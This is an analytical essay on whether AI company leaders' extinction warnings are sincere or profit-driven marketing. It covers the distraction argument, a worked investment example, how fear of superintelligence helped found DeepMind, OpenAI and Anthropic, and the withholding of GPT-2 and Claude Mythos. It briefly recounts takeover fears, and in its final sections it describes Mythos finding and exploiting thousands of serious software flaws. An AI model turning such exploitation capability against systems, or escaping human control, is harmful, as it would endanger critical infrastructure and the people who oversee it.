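A speaker's interest does matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* gives both fallacious and legitimate examples of arguments about a person's character or circumstances. Few people can check how a superintelligent machine would behave, so they rely mostly on testimony when a chief executive warns of extinction. How far the warning should move them depends on how much more likely the executive would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. If the executive would give it in either case because it is profitable, the warning is not evidence, and listeners should return to their earlier view rather than conclude that AI is safe.

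To discount a warning for bias, a listener also needs to know which way the speaker is biased. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) assumes the bias is towards complacency, because talk of risk threatens unregulated development and the livelihoods of the people doing it. If that is right, an executive who warns of extinction is speaking against their own interest and deserves more trust than usual. The listener therefore has to find out whether warnings help or hurt the companies before discounting them, and that is the question the critics are trying to settle.

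Some critics also suspect people with no AI to sell. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* argues that Altman at least uses apocalyptic marketing for actual products, whereas the worst doomers, including Yudkowsky, make panic itself their product and source of income. But almost anyone who studies a subject full time is paid for it, and critics of AI sell books too, so dismissing people who earn money from the subject would rule out nearly everyone who knows about it.

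Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the accusation in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, which has the same main title as the 2021 paper. In a section on attacks against people, they cite articles that treat public warnings, especially Elon Musk's, as a way to manipulate the news, win the technical race or increase sales. They reply that two years before one of these articles appeared, Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial, and add in a footnote that he had more marketable causes available, such as colonizing Mars. They also think it would be odd for a nonprofit think tank that wanted the public's money to choose such an obscure subject and study it for years.

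These replies are weak. Musk's gift is some evidence that he was worried, but he could be worried and still profit from his warnings. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy concede in another footnote that Musk and others may be speeding up AI research by making people interested in it, which is much of what the critics allege. They also argue that hiding risks will cost the field money in the long run, and if so, talking about them may be profitable. In their introduction they promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but they say later that they cannot in good faith tell whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda.

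The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a better argument for setting motives aside. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that said the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price thinks that people responsible for managing a risk should disregard attacks on the motives of those who raise it, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. His reason is that wrongly dismissing a warning can do far more harm than wrongly heeding one, so the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

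He uses the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough standard for the highest risk anyone might accept from AI that threatened humanity. To dismiss the danger by this standard, a person would have to be almost certain that it was unreal, and no amount of knowledge about a company's motives could make them that certain.

A familiar objection to this principle, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are the judgments of experts, so a critic can reasonably ask which experts gain from a high figure. The 2024 survey of conference researchers helps Price answer this critic, because most respondents had no company affiliation.

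### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim, as various critics make it, as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while recommending that they regulate themselves;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
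   - political leaders aim their legislation at possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's evidence carefully, and readers can do so because the paper sets out its argument step by step.

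*Hype and investment.* Besides crediting the boom to ChatGPT, Swoboda and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk need not make AI sound all-powerful. They cite research on how people might use existing kinds of AI to make biological weapons. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems. A critic can answer that the disputed warnings are mostly about superintelligence, which the biological weapons example doesn't address. No one has tested the ChatGPT explanation either, and frightening talk could have enlarged a boom that a popular product started. The paper is right that there is no evidence that such talk increased investment, but it offers little evidence to rule that out.

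*Executives in policy debates.* Swoboda and colleagues observe that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement along with the executives. They attribute the executives' prominence to the money and power the executives already had. This explains why politicians listen to Altman, but not what he chooses to tell them. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives who argue for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but they attribute this to ordinary commercial behaviour.

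Swoboda and colleagues infer from two events in 2024 that companies worry about harms that damage their brand, and that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. In February, Google withdrew Gemini's image feature for more testing after it made biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which chief executive Sundar Pichai called "unacceptable". In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks.

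Yudkowsky and Soares give another example on their book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. In 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, they write, he omitted this threat and listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and other present concerns. This counts against the claim that he uses warnings of extinction to distract legislators from present harms.

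The critics have a better answer about OpenAI's agreements, since they would largely expect a company to silence its employees' specific complaints while its leaders talk in public about a distant catastrophe. Google's apology is also weak evidence against them, because the pictures had already become a public embarrassment.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians have not turned away from AI's present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Both examples are American, however, and Kayser-Bril's account of Ursula von der Leyen and the AI Act is evidence for the opposite conclusion.

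*From these effects to distraction.* The second premise assumes a fixed supply of attention. The paper relies on a 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald to challenge this. He found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms, and funding for organizations that work on them, had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. The paper concedes there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about discrimination but may look useless to someone worried about extinction.

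Grunewald's trends are useful, but they don't settle whether extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. Overall public interest in AI rose sharply in 2023, so steady interest in those harms may have been a shrinking share of the total. The proper comparison is with the attention the harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Trends can't provide that comparison, but experiments on readers can come closer to it.

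A critic could also object to the way the argument is built. It requires all four effects, so disproving any one of them defeats it, whereas a real critic might need only one. If the claim were instead that warnings have at least one of these effects, and that any one of them causes some distraction, Swoboda and colleagues would have to rule out all four, and they allow that some distraction is possible. But this revised argument proves much less, since "some distraction" might be too little to matter. Swoboda and colleagues' verdict that the claim is "largely unsupported" is a fair judgment of the evidence critics have offered, but it does not show that the claim is false.

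### Why warn, if the result could be a shutdown?

Defenders of the warnings have a simpler reply, which also applies to the investment claim. If the public came to believe that an industry was likely to kill everyone, governments would presumably close it down, which would hurt the industry far more than rules about biased software or lost jobs. Extinction would therefore be a very poor choice of subject for an executive trying to divert attention from those problems. Swoboda and colleagues argue more mildly that the strategy would be risky for a company, because worried politicians would probably regulate today's products more, not less.

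The critics answer that the companies expect the fear to bring in money and don't expect a shutdown. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, expects the rich, rather than labour unions, consumer experts, academics or even engineers, to be in charge of any response to AI. He is also scornful of an Anthropic statement that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but might leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic would risk little by making that statement if it thought an effective slowdown was impossible.

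TechHQ's *The dangers of AI* suggests a more active strategy. It discusses a safety team announced while governments were taking an interest in AI's dangers, and argues that dealing with apparent existential threats in-house helps a company avoid the losses it would suffer if governments gained the power to shut down development. On this view, companies recognize that a ban is possible and offer to handle the dangers themselves instead.

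David Krueger, an AI researcher who defends the warnings, partly agrees about what the executives expect. He told Canadian members of parliament, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that it is "demonstrably false" to call the idea of human extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades old. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But he thinks they are desperate, because they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them. They would like someone to defuse the race but generally don't believe that anyone can. If Krueger is right, a frightened executive and a cynical one would both expect to stay in business, so the shutdown reply would be wrong to assume that a company which warns of extinction must expect serious consequences.

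A warning could also be profitable without endangering the company if listeners take it as boasting. They may remember that the product is powerful and ignore the risk of extinction. For this to work, people have to believe the warning enough to be impressed but not enough to vote for a ban, which is easier to achieve if investors and voters react differently. It was also easier in 2023 than in September 2026, when Axios reported that both American parties were rushing to slow or stop AI.

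### An invented example

Whether a warning raises an AI company's value depends on how much it impresses investors and how much it increases the chance of a ban. In an invented example, a company will be worth $2,000 billion if its AI proves transformative and governments don't ban it, and nothing otherwise. Investors put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent and the chance of a ban at 5 per cent. If the two are independent, the company's expected value is 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.95, or $190 billion.

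The chief executive now warns that the technology could end the human race. In response, investors raise their estimate of the chance of transformative AI to 12 per cent. They also expect a political reaction, so they raise their estimate of the chance of a ban to 10 per cent. The company's expected value becomes $2,000 billion × 0.12 × 0.90, or $216 billion. That is $26 billion more than before the warning, even though investors now think a ban is twice as likely.

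This happens because the estimate of success rose by a fifth, while the chance of escaping a ban fell only from 95 to 90 per cent. With the estimate of success at 12 per cent, the expected value falls back to $190 billion when the chance of a ban reaches about 21 per cent, and above that the warning is no longer profitable. So the shutdown reply works only if warnings make a ban fairly likely, and an executive who thinks a ban is possible but unlikely can still profit from talking about extinction.

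Rivals change the answer. A warning about AI in general may raise investors' hopes for every AI company, while politicians single out the company whose chief executive gave it. An identical rival that kept quiet would then be worth $2,000 billion × 0.12 × 0.95, or $228 billion. That is $12 billion more than the company that spoke, so each company would rather another gave the warning.

The speaker does worse still if the companies share the gain. Suppose investors can't tell which of four companies will succeed, so they spread the two extra percentage points equally among them. The speaker's chance of success rises only to 10.5 per cent, but its chance of a ban still rises to 10 per cent. Its value falls to $189 billion, slightly less than if it had said nothing, while each silent rival's value rises to $199.5 billion. On these figures, a company that cared only about money would keep quiet.

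The opposite arrangement favours warnings. Suppose only the speaker impresses investors, perhaps because it seems the most advanced and responsible of the four companies, but a ban would cover all of them. The speaker's value rises to $216 billion and each of the others falls to $180 billion, which brings the total down from $760 billion to $756 billion. A warning can therefore benefit the company that gives it while harming the industry as a whole, a possibility that the shutdown reply leaves out.

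None of this shows that investors actually behave this way, which only market evidence can establish. The example also assumes that they treat a warning of extinction only as a sign of AI's power. An investor who took the warning literally would have to consider that extinction would make the shares worthless.

### What would count against the critique

The LessWrong post *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their* draws two predictions from the idea that warnings are marketing. The first is that all AI companies would adopt talk of doom if it sold products, but the post says that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI have not. The second is that executives would talk about doom most when they were raising money, but Dario Amodei published a very hopeful essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", in 2024, while Anthropic was raising funds.

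Meta's silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may benefit most from letting a rival give the warning. The post is also inconsistent about xAI, because it begins by naming Musk, xAI's founder, among the people who warn that AI might wipe everyone out. The timing argument is a better test, but it requires a dated record of many statements, and one essay is a very small sample.

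Critics can make any such test useless by treating every result as support for their view. A critic might see investment rise after a series of warnings and conclude that fear attracts investors. If investment fell after the next series, the same critic might conclude that the companies were frightening people because they were desperate for money. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but if the critic accepts both, no change in investment could count against the critique.

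Probability theory explains why both results can't support the same claim. Before seeing the figures, a critic's confidence in the claim should equal the average of the confidence that would be justified after a rise and after a fall, weighted by how likely each is:

P(claim) = P(claim | rise) × P(rise) + P(claim | fall) × P(fall)

If a rise in investment would make the critic more confident, a fall must make the critic less confident, because the critic's current confidence is an average of the levels it would reach after each outcome, and an average can't be lower than both. A critic who would become more confident either way is not learning anything from the investment figures.

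The mistake is easy to make because self-interest can explain opposite actions. Kayser-Bril uses it to explain both why cigarette makers denied a danger and why AI companies proclaim one. His account is consistent because he says how each tactic was supposed to work. Without that detail, a profit motive could explain anything a company does.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about doomers in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say that the people who accuse them of work that will destroy the world share no standard argument for them to answer and no single unifying text. The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in dismissing the danger, but that interest doesn't refute their complaint, just as Altman's doesn't refute his warnings.

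The invented example suggests a way to test for a profit motive. An executive who warned only for profit should stop as a ban becomes likely, while one who warned out of fear would have no such reason to stop and might welcome the ban. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* calls the early warnings as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction, and says the executives who gave them are now telling everyone to calm down. We would expect this change from executives who had warned for profit and had begun to fear a ban. But the article also says that things are turning violent, which would give even a sincerely frightened executive a reason to tone down the warnings.

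## How fear of superintelligence helped found the AI companies

People worried about superintelligent machines long before anyone had an AI company to promote. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. In 1965, his former colleague I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

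In 2000, aged 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to build a superintelligence quickly, but once Yudkowsky came to see such a machine as deadly, the institute turned to the problem of giving it the right goals. In a 2008 book chapter, he argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for their atoms. The institute relied on donations and had no AI to sell.

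Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). The book also argues that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead that no rival could catch up, so its goals would shape the whole future. Anyone who accepts this and expects somebody to build a superintelligence has a reason to care who builds it first. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015, ten months before they launched OpenAI.

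### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but few people were interested. According to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), all three had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, places Hassabis and Thiel's meeting at the Singularity Summit, the annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel paid for. Hassabis had prepared for a year and hoped to catch Thiel's interest by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), making Thiel the first major investor in their company.

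Thiel's reasons are hard to determine because his firm stood to profit if DeepMind succeeded. Fear more clearly influenced Musk's investment. About two years later, over lunch at SpaceX, Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. Musk had never thought of that, and Metz and colleagues report that he soon invested to be closer to the creation of the technology. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and shared Yudkowsky's worries, invested through a fund in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

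The lunch at SpaceX is close to what critics of doom hype describe, since a founder mentioned extinction and a billionaire then invested in his company. But Musk wanted to keep an eye on something that frightened him, and he doesn't seem to have taken the warning as a sign of good returns.

The sale of DeepMind is better evidence about what its founders believed. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy the company, the founders set two conditions: no military use of its technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them a bigger payout but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google for $650 million. They still became rich, but turning down the larger payout suggests they took the conditions seriously.

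The conditions protected them less than they had hoped. The ethics board first met in August 2015, in a room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans there, and within months both were backing a rival. Sebastian Mallaby writes in his history of DeepMind, quoted in *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, that the two men used what they had heard "to double-cross" Hassabis, who had hoped to keep AI safe by gathering the best developers into a single team.

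### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the three companies whose founders' private messages are public in any quantity. Many came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid as they might be at a successful start-up. In November he suggested bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

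These messages suggest that the founders took the danger seriously in private, but Altman was writing to Musk, a potential donor whose fear of AI was well known. Someone who only wanted Musk's money might have sent the same email. Musk's own messages are harder to dismiss. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won. He had already fallen out with his friend Larry Page of Google, who called him a "specieist" at a party in July 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life.

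The founders also discussed publicity, and their emails give critics some support. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". Altman planned to hold back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running, and then to say that the work had made him think about the issue. This plan was calculated, but it doesn't show that he disagreed with the letter.

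The founders, however, advertised their own good intentions. The opening paragraphs Musk and Altman drafted for OpenAI's announcement promise AI that benefits humanity, from an organization with no duty to make money, and don't mention extinction. Further down, the published announcement did say that AI could badly damage society if people built or used it wrongly. On launch day, as DeepMind prepared large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, Altman reported that everyone felt great because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

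OpenAI's mission helped it hire people for less than its rivals would pay. It first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year, plus a share in the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm that Altman ran. It raised their salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. The shares made up part of the difference, but people who accepted such terms probably cared about the mission.

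Not everyone shared the fear. In *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, a Fortune column published days after the launch, Lashinsky (2015) wrote that he was not frightened of machines dominating humankind. He thought this might be because he had studied history, which suggested to him that people eventually harness technology.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk thought this would sound "hopeless" beside Google's and Facebook's spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI (2024), in a reply to his lawsuit, says that the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, donors gave about 14 per cent of the $1 billion, though the launch announcement had said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of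 it in the first few years. Musk claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, but DW reports that his own expert witness put the figure at $38 million.

One of the largest gifts came from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $30 million over three years, filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". In return, Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped to oversee safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected this partnership to do more good than the money. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records that in October it recommended $3.75 million over three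 years for MIRI, the institute that had done most to raise the alarm about AI. Although Open Philanthropy was trying to reduce the danger, it gave OpenAI, which was building AI, eight times as much as it gave MIRI.

Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger unrelated to the OpenAI backer of the same surname, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the $30 million grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must instead have wanted recognition as a serious AI safety venture. This is the legitimation claim, made about a single grant six years before the extinction statement. But Hoffman was inferring OpenAI's motive, and $30 million was not trivial for a nonprofit that raised only about $135 million in all.

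Brockman also had personal ambitions. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer questioned him about a 2017 journal entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman's stake in OpenAI was by then worth almost $30 billion. The entry shows that he thought about getting rich two years after the founding, but he could have believed in the danger at the same time.

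### "Better us than them"

Altman's first email to Musk contains an early version of an argument in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that careful people should build AI because others will build it anyway. OpenAI later used the same argument to justify much of its growth. The journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days inside OpenAI in August 2019, examines this reasoning in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future*, she compares it to the reasoning of past empires, which each claimed to be morally better than their rivals and said they therefore had to grow strong enough to beat them.

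A company can use the argument to excuse almost anything that helps it stay ahead. In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders calculated that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than they could raise in donations. So they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Hao said in PBS's *New book 'Empire of AI' investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT* that when she asked that summer what the mission was now, executives and employees insisted that it had not changed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, believed that OpenAI offered humanity its best chance of reaching AGI safely. According to a review of Hao's book in the Australian Book Review, he worried that bad actors might cut off his hand and use it on a palm scanner to steal the company's secrets.

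Safety research also became part of the race. In the chapter *Gods and Demons*, Hao (2025) lists several projects that began as safety work and then made OpenAI's products succeed. They include scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as it grows, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Dario Amodei, who led the work on the language model GPT-3, hoped that careful researchers could get ahead and use the lead to make their models safe. But competitors also learned from each published result what to try next. *What just happened?*, an essay from within the AI safety field, concludes that such work helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety".

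Hao describes the doomers and boosters around OpenAI as "preaching from the same bible". Both groups treated AGI as almost inevitable and claimed the moral authority to control it. Hao's description works better than Emily Bender's similar remark about the two camps, which did not fit Yudkowsky because he wants everyone to stop. Hao is mostly describing people who had agreed to build the technology. She also told Big Think that Musk and Altman had "an egotistical motive" from the start. That motive is compatible with fear, since a person who believes the future depends on who builds AI can easily come to think they should build it.

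This reasoning is harder to defend because the rivals were often people who also worried about extinction. Musk set up OpenAI partly because he feared DeepMind, whose founder had first warned him about superintelligence, and Amodei later left OpenAI because he distrusted Altman. Each new laboratory gave the others another competitor to worry about.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase that The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also quotes. Altman may have enjoyed crediting one of his severest critics, but the history of DeepMind's first investment supports his claim about its funding. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch wrecked a growing spirit of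 cooperation among AI researchers and damaged humanity's chances of survival, and he blames Musk for it.

### Anthropic

Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that he and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out. The attempt failed, and in 2021 about 15 of the group started Anthropic. Hao writes that Amodei thought Altman's lack of openness about the deal and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear could endanger humanity. Anthropic then presented itself, in contrast to OpenAI, as the principled company that put safety first.

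Anthropic's early investors were largely people who shared the worry. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round. FTX paid about $500 million of that for non-voting shares. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the three men as historically among the effective altruism movement's largest funders.

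As Hao explains, effective altruists rank problems by expected value, multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Combined with the longtermist view of future people, this makes even a small chance of extinction a high priority. Bankman-Fried credited Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, with persuading him to get rich so that he could give the money away. Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud after FTX collapsed in November 2022, so his stated reasons for investing are hard to trust.

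Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but did not want the profit motive to have much influence at the start. He says having investors who shared their concerns may also have helped them recruit. If he is right, investors worried about AI affected who owned Anthropic more than whether it existed. He has an interest in believing this, since it makes him less responsible for a company whose work he considers dangerous. The computer scientist Wei Dai, who shared his fears, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly to avoid signalling approval of its plans.

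Fear of superintelligence probably helped Anthropic more by attracting staff than by bringing in money it could not have raised elsewhere. According to Hao, online forums for effective altruism and AI safety encouraged their members to work at the major AI laboratories and influence them from inside. Membership grew quickly after GPT-3 convinced many people that the danger was closer than they had thought. Funding for AI safety research linked to effective altruism passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. The recruits joined Anthropic and OpenAI, where they refilled the safety teams that Amodei's group had left. Some came for the money and others from conviction, but Hao doesn't say how many of each.

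### Early believers and later investors

The sums that worried donors and investors provided were small compared with what large companies paid later.

| Company | Early money, much of it from people worried about superintelligence | Later corporate money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | $2.25 million from Thiel and his firm in 2010, then investments by Musk and Tallinn | $650 million from Google, to buy the company |
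| OpenAI | About $135 million in donations | $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, then another $2 billion |
| Anthropic | $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022 | $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google in 2023 |

The large companies had ordinary commercial reasons for investing in AI. Page wanted to buy DeepMind after he saw its software play Atari games. In 2012, for reasons unrelated to extinction, Google had also paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose program could recognize objects in photographs. Draft terms in the email archives show that in September 2016, less than a year after OpenAI's launch, Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million, under a heading about accelerating deep learning on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Bill Gates doubted that language models would work until August 2022, when he watched GPT-4 answer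 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test. By October, Microsoft was adding the technology to its online services.

The early money may still have mattered more than its size suggests. DeepMind had few other sources of funding in 2010, so Thiel's $2.25 million could have made more difference than Bankman-Fried's round twelve years later, when many investors wanted to own part of an AI company. Fear of superintelligence did help to fund the companies in those first years, which supports the investment claim. But Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy believed in the danger and paid people who promised to handle it, whereas critics usually describe a frightening advertisement that makes a product look powerful. The funders' belief fits the legitimation claim better, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies invented the fear. Yudkowsky's institute was ten years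 old when DeepMind began, and the companies drew on it for introductions, arguments and staff.

The believers wanted influence as well as safety research, but they kept little of that influence. Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board lasted only a few years. In November 2023 the board, which still had a formal duty to humanity rather than to investors, removed Altman because it no longer trusted him to build AI for everyone's benefit. Metz and colleagues report that the board backed down after five days, under pressure from large investors and from employees who threatened to leave with him.

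## Models held back as too dangerous

In February 2019, when Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI, the company announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Seven years later, Amodei's own company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the public for a similar reason. Critics of doom hype often cite these two launches, because a company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also telling everyone how powerful it is. BBC Future made this argument on 28 April 2026, three weeks after the Mythos announcement, in an article headed "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them".

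OpenAI warned about fake text and Anthropic about hacking, not extinction, and each was describing a model it had already built. Outsiders could use both models and, within months, compare the results with what the developers had said. Nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence this way before a superintelligence exists.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model that was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles or impersonate others online. The company also admitted that the model repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a version only 8 per cent of the full size and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

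AI researchers often published their models so that others could check and build on them, and some accused OpenAI of breaking this custom to get publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full GPT-2. It answered the objection that Photoshop already let anyone fake a picture by arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. This is a good argument for thinking about misuse before releasing a model, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

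In May 2019 OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions and watching how people used them. MIT Technology Review reported that the next version was about a quarter of the full size, and that selected research institutions were studying the full model in the meantime. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the interim findings OpenAI published that August. Its research partners found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released, and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. It released the full model in November, nine months after announcing GPT-2, and said it had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

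OpenAI was judging its own decision, but it had little reason to invent this finding, which did nothing to justify its original alarm. Some misuse could still have gone unnoticed if the text was very hard to detect, and the slow release may have prevented some harm by giving people time to prepare. But by August others had five copies of the model, so OpenAI alone could no longer keep it from anyone determined to misuse it, and the feared flood of fake news still hadn't appeared. The fear of machine-written propaganda was reasonable, but OpenAI seems to have overestimated what this model would do.

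Holding GPT-2 back cost OpenAI little money, since it wasn't selling the model, but it annoyed researchers whose respect OpenAI needed. The attention may have helped OpenAI win Microsoft's investment later that year, but Microsoft had been interested in the company since 2016, and there is no evidence that the withheld model influenced the deal.

### Claude Mythos

Mythos became news about two weeks before its launch, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post that called the model "a step change" in AI performance, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

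Anthropic's official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), followed on 7 April. The company said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that other developers would soon have similar models and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

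Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

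Outsiders couldn't immediately check most of the discoveries, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the details. When it later revealed a flaw, anyone could use the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had the same description in April.

### The reaction

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport quotes Thomas Friedman of the New York Times, who called the decision to withhold Mythos a "terrifying warning sign". Friedman thought that if the model became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organization could hack any major infrastructure system. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk. By early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered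 Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

Many security experts were calmer. The best known of them, Bruce Schneier (2026), called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He said it had worked, because reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims without questioning them. He added that OpenAI, presumably to win back some attention, then announced that its own new model was just as scary and would also stay private. But Schneier also wrote that everyone who was panicking was right about the problem, even if nobody could say exactly when it would arrive.

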